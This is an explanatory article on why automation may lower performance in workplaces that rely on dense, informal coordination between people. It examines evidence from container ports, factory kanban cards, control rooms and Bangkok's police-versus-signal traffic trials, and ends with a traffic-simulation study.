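# When automation lowers performance: work that depends on dense, informal coordination

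## What does it mean to say that automation lowers performance?

Automation is the transfer of a decision or an action from a person to a machine. Organisations usually automate to get more done, or to do it more safely or cheaply, and they often succeed. But in some busy workplaces, people appear to have kept traffic, trains, aircraft, ambulances or goods moving better than the automatic systems that their employers bought to replace them. One explanation is that the work depends on many quick adjustments between people that no system records, so a machine can take over the visible task and leave the adjustments undone.

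The settings where this may have happened are quite varied. Police officers sometimes take over from the signals at a jammed road junction and direct traffic by hand. Signallers at a crowded railway junction choose which late train goes first. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and in order. Ambulance dispatchers match crews to emergency calls. Warehouse pickers collect goods in aisles they share with other pickers and, increasingly, with robots. Drivers, and now driverless cars, have to settle who goes first where the rules of the road leave it open. Whether the explanation holds in these settings matters for predicting how fast AI will take over similar work and for deciding how people should oversee it.

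### Automation, decision support and the four stages

The usual definition of automation is broad. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as any function that a device performs independently and that a human used to perform. A narrower definition is better for discussing performance, in which automation means a machine carrying out a decision or an action that a person used to carry out. A machine that only informs or advises a person who still decides is decision support.

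A widely used scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, helps to draw that line by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. When a lorry arrives at the gate of a container port, for example, someone reads the number on the container, checks it against the booking, decides whether to admit the lorry, and lifts the barrier. If a camera reads the number and a program looks up the booking, but a clerk still decides, the port has decision support at its gate. Some terminals work this way. In *Port Technology*, a 2024 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, operators describe gates where cameras and radio tags capture the details and a clerk then verifies them.

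Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and to what extent. The extent is called the level of automation. At a low level, the machine offers a person some options. At higher levels, it proposes one and waits for approval, or acts unless the person vetoes the choice in time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anybody. A port can have a high level of automation for gathering information and a low level for making decisions, so calling it "automated" conveys very little. In an override, a person replaces the machine's decision with another. The manual fallback is how people do the work when the automation is off or has failed.

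The effect of automation seems to depend on which stage of the work is automated. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), drawing on earlier research, reports that automating the gathering of information, its analysis and the final action tends to bring more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision. Evidence from ports supports this only partly. Most of the 34 port authorities, operators and other parties that GAO interviewed agreed that technologies such as gate systems and shared data platforms had improved performance. They disagreed about driverless cranes and vehicles, which belong to the action stage. Perhaps the stages are harder to separate in a container yard than in theory. Stacking containers with a driverless crane also means automating the decision, many times an hour, about what to do with a container that is slightly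 out of place.

### Dense coordination and informal coordination

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Among people, this means fitting one's actions to those of others who also affect the result. Much of this can follow explicit procedures. In the paper's example, three workers who need the same machine can take turns in order of arrival, keep to time slots, let a manager choose, or bid for it. A computer could apply most of these procedures as well as a foreman could.

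Coordination is dense when many parties affect one another within seconds or minutes and there is little slack. The idea is close to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, explains that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has begun. Density also depends on the number of parties involved and, in part, on how the system is designed. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* observes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible.

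Coordination can also be informal, meaning that it happens through glances, talk, habit, favours and bent rules that no system records. It depends on common ground, which is what people doing a joint task know and know that the others know. Kraut and Streeter (1991), in *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development*, defined informal communication as personal, interactive and between peers, unlike documents that carry information one way. Their category is slightly wider because it includes casual email, which leaves a record.

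Density and informality can each occur without the other. Coordination in a container terminal run by fixed rules is dense, because cranes, vehicles and stacks can delay one another within a minute or two, but it is formal, because software tracks every box and directs every move. The formality depends on how the terminal is run, and a port can also be run informally. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports*, an article based on a 2017 survey, uses the term "management by hero" for the oldest style of running a port, in which workers link the steps and direct the yard themselves.

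Kraut and Streeter describe the opposite case, a department of 30 people at a software company that both worked out what a program should do and wrote it. They did this mostly by talking, with sketchy documents to help. Nobody had to respond within seconds, and a question could usually wait a few hours. Across the 65 projects in Kraut and Streeter's survey, staff relied heavily on unscheduled meetings and similar talk whatever the project's size or stage, so informality is not a sign of time pressure.

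Coordination in some workplaces is both dense and informal. Faraj and Xiao (2006), in *Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations*, studied a medical trauma centre, where staff decide quickly under great uncertainty and a mistake can be catastrophic. They emphasised expertise and dialogue rather than the rules and structures emphasised by older theories of organisation. The explanation being tested is about workplaces like this. If automation lowered performance just as much where coordination is dense but formal, the unrecorded adjustments between people could hardly be the reason.

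### Three comparisons that people often confuse

"The machine does it better than a person" can mean at least three things. A task comparison compares the machine alone with a person alone at the same task, using the person's measured performance as the human baseline. A system comparison compares the whole workplace before and after automation. A team comparison compares a person working with the machine to the person alone and the machine alone. A good result in a task comparison does not guarantee a good result in a system comparison, because automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

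An invented example shows how results can differ between a trial and a working day. A crane driver in a small yard loads a lorry in 120 seconds, and an automatic crane does it in 100. In a trial where every lorry has parked correctly, the driver loads 30 an hour and the automatic crane loads 36. On a working day, one lorry in ten is an exception, a case that the automation cannot handle, or handles wrongly, and that a person must resolve. Suppose a lorry has stopped at an angle. The driver leans out and waves it straight, which takes 30 seconds. The automatic crane halts for 300 seconds while a supervisor walks over from the office.

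| Who loads | Usual time per lorry | Extra time per exception | Lorries per hour in the trial | Lorries per hour on a working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane driver | 120 s | 30 s | 30 | 29.3 |
| Automatic crane, supervisor in the office | 100 s | 300 s | 36 | 27.7 |
| Automatic crane, attendant in the yard | 100 s | 30 s | 36 | 35.0 |

The automatic crane does better than the driver in the task comparison, but the yard loads fewer lorries after automation than before. The crane saves 20 seconds on every lorry but loses an extra 270 seconds on every exception, so it falls behind once exceptions exceed about 7 in 100 lorries. With an attendant who could straighten a lorry as fast as the driver did, it would outperform both the driver and the automatic crane alone, but the yard would have to pay the attendant's wage.

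Real terminals show a similar gap between trials and daily operation. TBA designs automated terminals and supplies their software. TBA's *Applying new technologies in an existing automated terminal* reports that these terminals do very well in simulation, at more than 35 moves an hour under peak conditions, but often do worse once they go live. TBA also sells remedies for this shortfall, but as a designer of such terminals it has little to gain by inventing it.

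Fair comparisons of automated and conventional systems are hard to find. An executive of a global port operator told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals average in the low 20s of moves per hour, while many conventional terminals reach the high 30s. This is one executive's estimate, and the terminals may differ in much besides automation. A US operator gave GAO a before-and-after case, having spent ten years converting its conventional terminals into a single automated one. Officials there said that capacity had doubled and that the terminal had become the most productive in the country. But the rebuilding changed the site and nearly all the equipment at the same time, so it is not known how much of the gain came from removing people from the machines.

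### What counts as performance

Performance, too, has several measures, including throughput, average delay, worst delay, safety and cost. Throughput is the amount of work done in a given time. GAO calls this productivity and distinguishes it from efficiency, which is doing the work with the fewest resources. Average delay is how long people or goods wait on average, and worst delay is the longest that any of them wait. These two delays can differ sharply. If nine callers wait 3 minutes for an ambulance and a tenth waits 23, the average is 5 minutes, the same as if all ten had waited 5, but only the second service is tolerable for a patient whose heart has stopped.

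Automated ports can gain on one measure while losing on another. Executives, suppliers and academics in a McKinsey survey of more than 40 people estimated that operating expenses at automated ports fell by 15 to 35 percent, but that productivity also fell, by 7 to 15 percent. These are the impressions of people in the trade, and the survey is now old, but the pattern is plausible. Respondents also found automated ports safer and more predictable, with less disruption from things like shift changes. One terminal operator told GAO that it had two or three injuries a month before it introduced automated cranes, and none in the months since.

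Whether automation lowers costs depends on whether the initial outlay is counted. McKinsey estimated that a newly built automated terminal would need operating expenses 25 percent below those of a conventional one to justify that outlay. A terminal that saved only 15 percent would be cheaper to run but still a poor investment.

Measured performance also depends on when it is measured. A system with plenty of spare capacity can absorb a slow decision that would cause a queue at saturation, when demand is close to or above what the system can handle. An average over a quiet year can hide bad performance both at saturation and during disruptions, which are departures from the plan, such as a closed platform or a surge of calls, that force many decisions to be remade. For example, a few of GAO's interviewees said that rain or fog can blind the cameras and sensors of a remote or automated crane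 when a driver in the cab might still be able to see.

### Why successes must be counted too

Well-known failures are a biased sample. When an automatic system halts a public service, journalists report it and officials hold an inquiry, and the resulting documents make the case easy to study. Officials don't hold inquiries into systems that work, such as a port gate that opens when it should. Six failures would be alarming among ten installations but fairly reassuring among a thousand, so readers can't judge how common failure is without also knowing how many systems were installed.

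Other biases favour automation. One terminal operator told GAO that it had tried remote crane operation in its yard, found it slower and gone back to conventional equipment. Small reversals like this seldom make the news, while vendors have an incentive to publicise successful installations. Automated equipment also needs large volumes of cargo to pay for itself, so the ports that buy it tend to be big and busy already. Caltrans, California's transport department, notes that conclusions about the effects of port automation in the United States differ sharply across studies, unions, operators and contracts.

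Broader studies of ports suggest that automation does not reliably raise productivity, but this does not show that automation lowers it. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded that automated ports are "generally not more productive" than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). At the time of the Forum's study, 53 terminals, with about 4 percent of world capacity, had some automation. *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023), a summary by the Spanish research institute CIMNE of its own study, reaches the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025) scored 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean on how much cargo they handled for their land and equipment, then tested whether the more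 automated ports scored higher. They found that automation alone did not necessarily raise efficiency; gains also required integration into daily operations, staff training and gradual investment.

"Not more productive" is a weaker finding than "less productive", but people who quote such studies often treat the first as the second. The evidence that automation made ports less productive is weaker than the evidence that it failed to make them more productive. It consists of McKinsey's survey and the accounts of two operators, who told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, contrary to their expectations.

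Automation has also had successes. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation*, early adopters had underestimated several benefits, including lower emissions, faster truck turnaround and an end to labour-related disruptions. McKinsey credits some early movers in mining with improvements of 20 to 40 percent in cost and productivity, and cites estimates of 10 to 30 percent for warehousing. It rates both sectors as about as complex as ports, so complexity alone is a poor explanation of why ports did worse.

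## Why would dense, informal coordination defeat a machine?

A machine can do its task well and still leave a workplace worse off. It may lack facts that the staff have, or stop colleagues from catching one another's mistakes. People may be unable to predict or redirect it. It may serve the official goals at the expense of unwritten ones, or follow a plan that worked only because people kept adjusting it. Most of the evidence for these five mechanisms comes from observing people at work. These observations show what people do to keep work going, but seldom how much performance would fall if they stopped doing it.

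### Missing information

*Of maps and scripts* (Schmidt, 1999) describes a manufacturer, Repro Equipment, that coordinated cabinet production with kanban, a Japanese system of cards. Each container of parts carries a card. When a worker has used up the parts, the card goes back to the workstation that makes them, where it serves as an order for another batch. Nobody may make a part without a card.

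The cards work well while demand is steady, but Repro's demand fluctuated sharply. When a special model used up the last of a rare part, the card triggered a new batch even if nobody would need the part for months, and the batch tied up machines needed for urgent orders. A forklift driver who had heard from the order office about a rush order might keep the card in a back pocket for a while. Workers also ordered some parts early or changed batch sizes. Managers were delighted when they found out, and the chief executive said that without these workers the firm would have "gone bust a long time ago".

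A machine that followed the cards perfectly would have done worse than the driver, even if its judgement was good, because it had no record of the rush order. If the missing record was the only problem, entering rush orders into the system would have solved it.

Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a Xerox report that became an influential book in 1987, gives a reason to doubt that designers could list every such fact in advance. Suchman cites an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. The more precision Garfinkel demanded, the longer the task grew, because every explanation needed further explanation, and the students eventually gave up. The exercise is good evidence that a complete list is impossible, but a machine seldom needs one, and the forklift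 driver's decision, for example, depended on a single fact.

### Errors that colleagues catch

In *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff (1991) studied the control rooms of the London Underground. A line's controller and an information assistant had formally separate jobs, but according to AcaWiki's summary of the study, each overheard the other's calls and used them to work out what was happening. Each could then phone a driver or make an announcement without waiting for a briefing, while apparently attending only to their own work.

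Someone who overhears a decision can also notice if it is wrong. If a program silently decided which train to hold, the assistant would have nothing to overhear. People routinely make such corrections in conversation. Suchman describes how a frown or a missing nod can prompt a speaker to explain a point again. The Underground study shows that colleagues could correct one another, but not how many errors they caught.

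A machine may make fewer errors than people do, so whether it causes more harm depends on how many of the errors colleagues catch. Suppose that dispatchers make 10 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and colleagues catch 8 of them, leaving 2 that do harm. A program that makes only 4 mistakes would be more accurate than the dispatchers, but if nobody catches any of the 4, twice as many mistakes would do harm.

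### Predicting and redirecting the machine

People who work together closely need partners who can coordinate with them as well as be accurate. According to *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another when conditions change, and maintain common ground.

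Sharing information does not guarantee common ground. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander and a staff member both had access to this information, but the commander could not tell whether the staff member had noticed it, and called to make sure.

Automation on aircraft can make this worse. Klein and colleagues report that the most automated flight management systems often leave pilots wondering what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Automation can also compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm, but one with a fixed threshold tends to go off either too late or so early that it goes off too often.

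Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must therefore ensure from the start that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it. A more capable machine may be harder to predict because, as Klein and colleagues point out, a system that adapts to people can confuse them. Machines can also have trouble predicting people, as when robots freeze in crowds because they can't tell who will give way.

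These papers offer arguments and examples rather than measurements, but they imply a testable claim that partial automation could be worse than either none or full automation. With full automation, no staff remain who need to predict what the machine will do.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Planning software traditionally takes a set of goals and returns a complete plan, but Klein and colleagues note that people often renegotiate the goals when the situation changes. Repro's workers did something similar. Their employer had adopted the cards to make the right parts at the right time, and the workers broke the rule when obeying a card would have defeated that purpose.

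An invented railway example shows how much can depend on an unwritten goal. A signaller holds a train carrying 400 passengers for 30 seconds so that 40 people from a late connection can board. This saves those 40 people a half-hour wait, or 20 hours in total, and delays the passengers already on board by a little over 3 hours in total. A program designed only to minimise train delay would send the train off on time. It would score better than the signaller on the official measure but provide a worse service.

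Staff may also bend rules for less admirable unwritten goals, such as helping a friend or finishing a shift early, and a machine that prevents this could improve the service. We need to know what staff were trading off before we treat their departures from the rules as skill.

### Plans and the work of fitting tasks together

Suchman's main argument is about plans in general, and it opens with a contrast between two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and currents. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman argued that all human action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. A plan is like a map, which Suchman points out can omit most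 of the terrain because the traveller can see it. A machine that has only the plan cannot see what the plan omits.

Suchman supported this with a study of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had based the system on plans they assumed users would follow. Suchman concluded that the system's insensitivity to users' particular circumstances was a fundamental limitation.

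Following a plan therefore takes work that the plan does not list. Sociologists who studied hospitals used the term articulation work for dividing, scheduling and meshing tasks so that separate people can produce one result. *Taking CSCW Seriously*, a 1992 paper by Schmidt and Liam Bannon, argued that tools for coordinating work need articulation work themselves. An issue of the newsletter 1992 that discusses the paper, also titled *Taking CSCW Seriously* (2020), gives the example of teams that use project-management software but also keep a wall of sticky notes, where they sort things out before entering them into the software. An employer who automates only the listed tasks may leave this work undone or pass it to the remaining workers.

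But Schmidt later argued that researchers had taken Suchman's conclusions too far. In one influential study, Suchman had watched two clerks in an accounts office work out what a supplier had already been paid after the original purchase order went missing. The clerks treated the official procedure as a guide to what the finished records should look like, not as a sequence of steps. As Schmidt pointed out, the clerks were recovering from a breakdown, so the case shows little about how clerks use procedures on a normal day.

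Some plans are more like scripts. Pilots go through a checklist in order because its designers wanted to limit improvisation. Repro's workers normally made whatever a card told them to make, without debate, and even when they pocketed a card they left the rest of the system running. *Plans as Situated Action*, which draws on the design of a computer system for a hospital, also concludes that plans are essential to getting work done. So how much improvisation matters probably depends on how often normal conditions break down. Where exceptions are rare, a machine can follow the script while a few people handle the exceptions.

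### How to tell the mechanisms apart

A comparison of a workplace before and after automation could distinguish these mechanisms if it measured more than total output.

| Mechanism | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The machine catches up once it receives the facts that staff had | The gap remains when both have the same facts |
| Lost repair | More errors do harm, although the machine makes no more errors than staff did | Colleagues had caught few errors before automation |
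| Lost common ground | Performance improves when staff can see and redirect the machine's next moves, with its decision rules unchanged | Better displays and controls make no difference |
| Unstated goals | Experienced staff depart from the official goal in the same way, and the machine does as well as they do once designers add the missing goal | Staff depart from it inconsistently, or for their own convenience |
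| Unlisted work | Jobs stall between tasks that the machine completes correctly, or staff spend more time on workarounds | Work runs to plan with no extra workarounds |

### Why a small loss matters when there is little slack

Any of these mechanisms might reduce capacity by only a few percent, as the automatic crane did in the invented container yard. Near saturation, even that loss can lower performance sharply, and the simplest model of a queue shows why.

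In this model, the average time that a job spends in the system, including both waiting and service, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the capacity and λ the arrival rate, both in jobs per hour. The formula follows from two steps. The average number of jobs in the system is λ / (μ − λ), and dividing that number by the arrival rate gives the average time each job spends there. With 54 arrivals an hour and a capacity of 60, there are 54 / 6 = 9 jobs in the system on average, and each spends 9/54 of an hour there, or 10 minutes. If capacity falls by 5 percent to 57, the average time rises to 20 minutes. The loss is only 3 jobs an hour, but the system had only 6 to spare.

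| Arrivals per hour | Average time, capacity 60 | Average time, capacity 57 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 min | 2.2 min | 11% |
| 45 | 4.0 min | 5.0 min | 25% |
| 54 | 10.0 min | 20.0 min | 100% |

The model assumes a single server, such as one crane or one clerk. Jobs arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate that is below capacity. Service times also vary at random, with many short jobs and a few long ones, and nobody gives up and leaves. Changing some of these assumptions affects the numbers more than the pattern. For example, if every job took the same time, the averages would be about 5.5 and 10.5 minutes, so the loss of capacity would still nearly double the average.

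The most important assumption is that the load stays the same long enough for the average to settle. With 54 arrivals and a capacity of 57, that can take a day or more, so a one-hour rush would end long before the average time had doubled. People also adapt, as when drivers choose another route or staff take shortcuts to clear a backlog.

The effect works in both directions. If automation raised capacity by 5 percent, to 63, the average time would fall from 10 minutes to under 7. A lack of slack therefore explains why a small difference in capacity matters so much, but not why a machine would do worse than people.

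The formula also treats one queue in isolation, but in dense coordination each delay affects other people's work. Perrow's theory of accidents covers these knock-on effects. Its second dimension, besides tight coupling, is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* defines as the potential for unfamiliar or unexpected interactions between the parts of a system. Perrow argued that when a system has both, even a small local failure can sometimes cascade and bring down the whole system.

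Perrow saw a dilemma in running such systems. Tight coupling favours central control, because there is no time for local experiments. Complexity favours local control, because often only the people closest to a problem can understand it. Informal coordination may partly resolve this dilemma. In Perrow's table of the two dimensions, people in a loosely coupled system can change the order of steps, use another method or find a substitute that nobody had planned for. Experienced staff do these things informally. If automation fixes the order of steps and removes the spare people, it may make the system more tightly coupled.

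This extends Perrow's theory, which is about accidents and grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory doesn't directly concern everyday delays. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that it is too limited as an approach to safety and proposes a different approach.

### Rival explanations

Automation can also fail for reasons that have little to do with coordination. Poor sensors are the hardest of these to distinguish from missing information. If fog obscures a crane camera's view, the machine lacks a fact that a driver in the cab would have, but no informal exchange between people has been lost. The designers meant the system to capture that fact, so a better camera would fix the problem. It would not have helped with the driver's pocketed card, because Repro's system had no place for the information behind it.

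Bad software should be easier to recognise. A program with a serious bug will often make the same mistake when engineers replay the same inputs, even with no colleagues or customers present, and performance should recover once they fix it. A rushed introduction should produce a dip that fades as staff learn the system and engineers adjust it. Studies that stop after a few months can make this dip look permanent. But two port operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower after several years, which a rushed introduction does not explain well.

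Another possibility is that the algorithms of the time were too weak. In *On rereading*, an essay on Suchman's book, Duguid (2013) describes two ways to interpret a machine's failure to live up to its promise. The machine may have lacked computing power, in which case faster chips will solve the problem, or the idea that a machine can do what people do may be wrong. Many well-known failures of automation date from the 1980s and 1990s, when computers were very slow by today's standards, so these failures can't show which explanation is right. A fair test would give a modern algorithm the same situations and information. If it outperformed the staff, a lack of computing power would be the better explanation.

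These causes often occur together, as they did when London's automated ambulance dispatch failed in 1992, so an inquiry that finds one does not rule out the others. Comparing workplaces may be more informative. A faulty sensor or program should do about as much damage in a terminal where work follows fixed rules as in a control room where staff coordinate by talking. If losses were consistently larger in the control room, even with equally good equipment, that would be evidence that informal coordination matters.

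### Could better data make informal coordination unnecessary?

People may coordinate informally only because they lack something better. The forklift driver had to hear about the rush order in conversation because the cards could not convey it, and the brigade commander had to make a call because the display did not show who had seen what. On this view, informal coordination compensates for missing information, and better data and machines that learn will gradually remove the need for it.

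Schmidt describes a supporting case at Foss Electric, a Danish company that was developing an instrument for testing milk. Its programmers had previously worked alone or in pairs, but this time eleven of them had to write some 200,000 lines of code together. They coordinated informally, by sharing offices, talking and holding meetings, but they lost track of the state of the project and almost abandoned their goals for the software. They recovered by introducing a form for reporting bugs, rules about who dealt with each report, and a binder that everyone could consult. However, the programmers did not have to respond to one another within seconds, so the case is weaker evidence about a control room.

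Machine learning also weakens some of the older objections. Suchman was criticising programs in which programmers tried to write down common sense, such as a list of the usual steps in a visit to a restaurant. A system that learns from examples does not need such a list. Machines also could not hold much of a conversation in 2004, when Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into the agreements people make when they work together. A language model can now send a colleague a question about what a message meant and an explanation of its planned next step.

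A system can learn only from what someone has recorded, and informal coordination leaves no record. An employer could install cameras and microphones, but staff might behave differently in front of them, and some useful rule-bending probably survives only because no manager has to approve it in writing. Adding a machine also changes the work, so records of how people dealt with one another may be a poor guide to how they will deal with the machine. More data would also not settle whether it is right to make 400 passengers wait for 40.

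If machines do worse than people mainly because they lack information, the gap should narrow as sensors and records improve, even if nobody redesigns how people and machines work together. A gap that persisted after the machine had all the staff's information would need another explanation.

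## Do police officers direct a jammed road junction better than signals do?

Road junctions are a good place to compare people with machines, because researchers can measure delay and change who is in control. In Bangkok, traffic police have often switched signals at busy junctions to manual and chosen which road gets the green light. In the 1980s, researchers from the University of Leeds compared these officers with automatic signals in three trials. The officers did slightly better at a single junction, the signals did slightly better along a road with four junctions, and the officers did better inside a network of ten.

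### One junction against a timer

In *Control of Congestion at Highly Congested Junctions*, May and Montgomery (1986) wanted to know whether fixed-time signals could cope at Bangkok's main junctions and free police officers for other work. Only 9 percent of the city's land was road at the time, and these junctions carried very heavy traffic for more than 12 hours a day. A fixed-time signal repeats the same sequence of greens, called a cycle, and each green lasts a set time whatever traffic arrives.

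The first site was 2 kilometres from the next signal and handled up to 8,600 vehicles an hour. An attempt in November 1984 failed because the researchers had misjudged the traffic. In March 1985 they tried again, alternating between signals and police over six days. The signals kept to a 180-second cycle, while the officers' cycles ranged from 180 to 380 seconds and varied in order. The researchers adjusted the timings during the trial, and on the last two days the average delay was 155 seconds per vehicle under the signals and 150 under the officers. The police then kept the timings for another two weeks, until roadworks ended the trial, and never needed to step in.

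Montgomery and May (1986), in *Control of Congestion at Highly Saturated Signalised Intersections*, explain why an officer should do better than a timer at a single junction. When the junction is nearly saturated, even a small surge in traffic can cause long delays. An officer can see the surge and respond at once, and so may waste less time overall, even while holding each green for longer than is ideal. This advantage comes from observing the traffic rather than from dealing with colleagues, so a signal with good sensors could have it too.

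### Four junctions on Rama IV Road

Montgomery and May expected signals to compare better with police officers when several junctions were involved, because engineers can coordinate the timing of signals across junctions. They tested this in July 1985 at four junctions on Rama IV Road, between 350 and 900 metres apart. The busiest handled up to 15,000 vehicles an hour.

The researchers calculated the signal timings with TRANSYT, a British program designed to let groups of vehicles pass through successive greens without stopping. This is impossible at saturation, when every vehicle has to wait at each junction. Preventing queues from backing up into the previous junction then matters more, and one did back up on the first day. The researchers made 18 adjustments over five days, so the signals' performance was partly due to engineers who watched the road and corrected the program's timings.

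The trial compared four days of signals with four days of police control, leaving out Mondays, when traffic was lighter. Vehicles spent a total of 2,792 vehicle-hours per hour on these roads under the signals, 6 percent less than the 2,973 under the police. On the best day for the signals, 4 July, the total was 2,336, which was 21 percent less than under the police.

Neither figure is strong evidence. Results on the days police directed traffic ranged from 2,589 to 3,323, so a difference of 181 between the averages could easily be chance. The 21 percent figure compares the signals' best day with an average police day, and the best police day was 13 percent better than that average.

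May and Montgomery attribute the 21 percent to a day without serious incidents, but even this is doubtful. Montgomery and May's log for 4 July lists two broken-down vehicles and a freight train that blocked an exit for about 7 minutes, although their discussion dates the blockage to 3 July. However, the comparison was in some ways unfair to the signals. The signals' four days included a tropical rainstorm and a first day of poor timings, while the police had no serious incidents.

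### Ten junctions in one police precinct

*Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks* (Quinn, Montgomery and May, 1988) reports the largest trial, which took place in April and May 1987 at ten junctions around Bamrungmuang Road. More than 60 people counted vehicles, measured queues and recorded number plates. They could not record every plate, so they timed only Mercedes, BMW and Peugeot cars, which they could recognise by their badges. The researchers surveyed one week of police control and then six days of signals, but left the first day of signals out of the averages because of extreme weather and an unusual number of incidents.

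| Measure, 3.30 to 6.00 pm | Police | Signals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the network, vehicle-hours per hour | 413 | 477 | +15% |
| Distance travelled, vehicle-kilometres per hour | 4,755 | 4,968 | +4.5% |
| Average speed | 11.5 km/h | 10.4 km/h | −10% |
| Times a stationary queue formed at an entry point, per day | 199 | 165 | −17% |
| Average queue on Rama I Road | 426 m | 295 m | −31% |

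Vehicles inside the network moved faster under the police. Quinn (1988), in a companion paper also titled *Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks*, describes how the officers achieved this. The critical junction was at the eastern end of Bamrungmuang Road. When its light turned red, the line of stopped cars grew back towards the junctions behind it. Just before the line reached the next junction, the officer there gave the main road a green light. Cars going straight on couldn't move far, but drivers turning at the critical junction could still get through, because no signal controlled those turns. Once the light at the critical junction turned green again, the officers at the junctions behind it went back to alternating between roads.

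TRANSYT ranked a different arrangement higher, but it did not model the uncontrolled turns, and Quinn concluded that the officers' arrangement could be the best option. The signals were also less flexible. Under the officers, the cycle averaged 361 seconds at the critical junction, 262 at the next and 170 at the one after that, whereas the automatic system could not vary the cycle at a single junction.

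On Rama IV Road, each junction belonged to a different police precinct, while the officers in the 1987 trial worked within one precinct and, according to Quinn and colleagues, coordinated well. The signals did better where officers worked separately and worse where they worked together, as one would expect if coordination between people mattered. But these are only two sites, and the officers may not have needed much communication, since someone who can see the queue coming can time a green light without talking to anyone.

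Some of the officers' advantage also came from making other drivers wait longer. After 4.30 pm, they favoured traffic on Bamrungmuang Road over traffic arriving along Rama I Road, where the queue stretched into a neighbouring precinct. That precinct's commander usually complained about the queue but didn't during the signal trial. The researchers started timing a car only when it passed an entry point, so the police figures left out much of the wait in that queue. Nobody measured the delay further east, so we can't tell whether the officers saved time overall or partly moved the delay into the neighbouring precinct.

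The new signal timings also began each afternoon's trial with congestion already in place, because officers had left the junctions on outdated timings beforehand. Average speed under the new timings rose day by day, reaching 11.2 km/h on 6 May, when vehicles covered 10 percent more distance than on an average day under police control. It fell to 9.9 km/h the next day, when there were major incidents. Average speed also fell to 9.9 km/h under police control on 24 April, when a fire engine blocked part of a road for 15 minutes.

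### How well did the officers work when nobody was watching?

Quinn and colleagues had also run a smaller survey in March 1987, without the police knowing. They repeated it in May, after the signals had been running for some time. The results for Bamrungmuang Road look quite different from those of the main trial.

| Period | Control | Average speed on Bamrungmuang Road |
|---|---|---|
| March | Police, unaware of the survey | 8.0 km/h |
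| April | Police, main trial | 10.8 km/h |
| Late April and early May | Signals, main trial | 8.5 km/h |
| Late May | Signals, follow-up | 9.6 km/h |

Traffic moved 20 percent faster under the signals in late May than under the unobserved officers in March. On a nearby route from Plupplachai Road, the speeds were equal, at 5.4 km/h. Perhaps the officers worked harder during the main trial because they knew that researchers were comparing them with a machine. Schools were also on holiday in April, which may have made the officers' job easier, though the signals' main trial fell in the holidays too. If being observed did matter, the main trial measured the officers at their best, and they performed worse on an ordinary afternoon.

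Later summaries can make these trials seem to contradict one another. The savings of 6 and 21 percent come from Rama IV Road in 1985, but Quinn and colleagues repeat them in the introduction to their report on the 1987 trial. Box (2014), in *Supervised learning from human performance at the computationally hard problem*, cites that report for the claim that the police outperformed the signals on all measures in all but a few scenarios. This claim is about the 1987 trial and overstates its result. When the signals were in control, queues at the edge of the network were less frequent and slightly more vehicles left it.

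Box also notes that Bangkok kept the signals even though they performed worse. They stayed in use throughout May, and the police commander was satisfied with them. But engineers had to switch the special timings on and off every day, and when the project ended they were still looking for a way to make the switching routine. Delay was not the only consideration, since signals could free officers for other duties.

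### A person in control of simulated traffic

The Bangkok trials compared officers who could see the traffic with timers that could not detect it. Modern signals have sensors, and Box tested two such systems widely used in cities, MOVA for single junctions and SCOOT for small groups of junctions. Both adjust the lights using metal detectors buried in the road.

Box turned a traffic simulation into a computer game in which the player watched the roads from above. The game paused every 10 seconds of simulated time so that the player could choose which movements got a green light at each junction. Box then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to choose as the player had in similar traffic. One version received the kind of sensor data that MOVA and SCOOT use, and another received richer data based on the position and speed of every vehicle. For comparison, Box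 trained a network of the same design on the richer data by trial and error, without a human example.

| Controller | Information | Average delay, one junction | Average delay, three junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVA (one junction) or SCOOT (three) | Road sensors | 24.0 s | 49.8 s |
| Network trained on the player | Road sensors | 21.5 s | 33.3 s |
| Self-taught network | Positions and speeds | 23.2 s | 27.2 s |
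| Network trained on the player | Positions and speeds | 18.3 s | 25.4 s |
| Player | Animated view | 16.7 s | 25.4 s |

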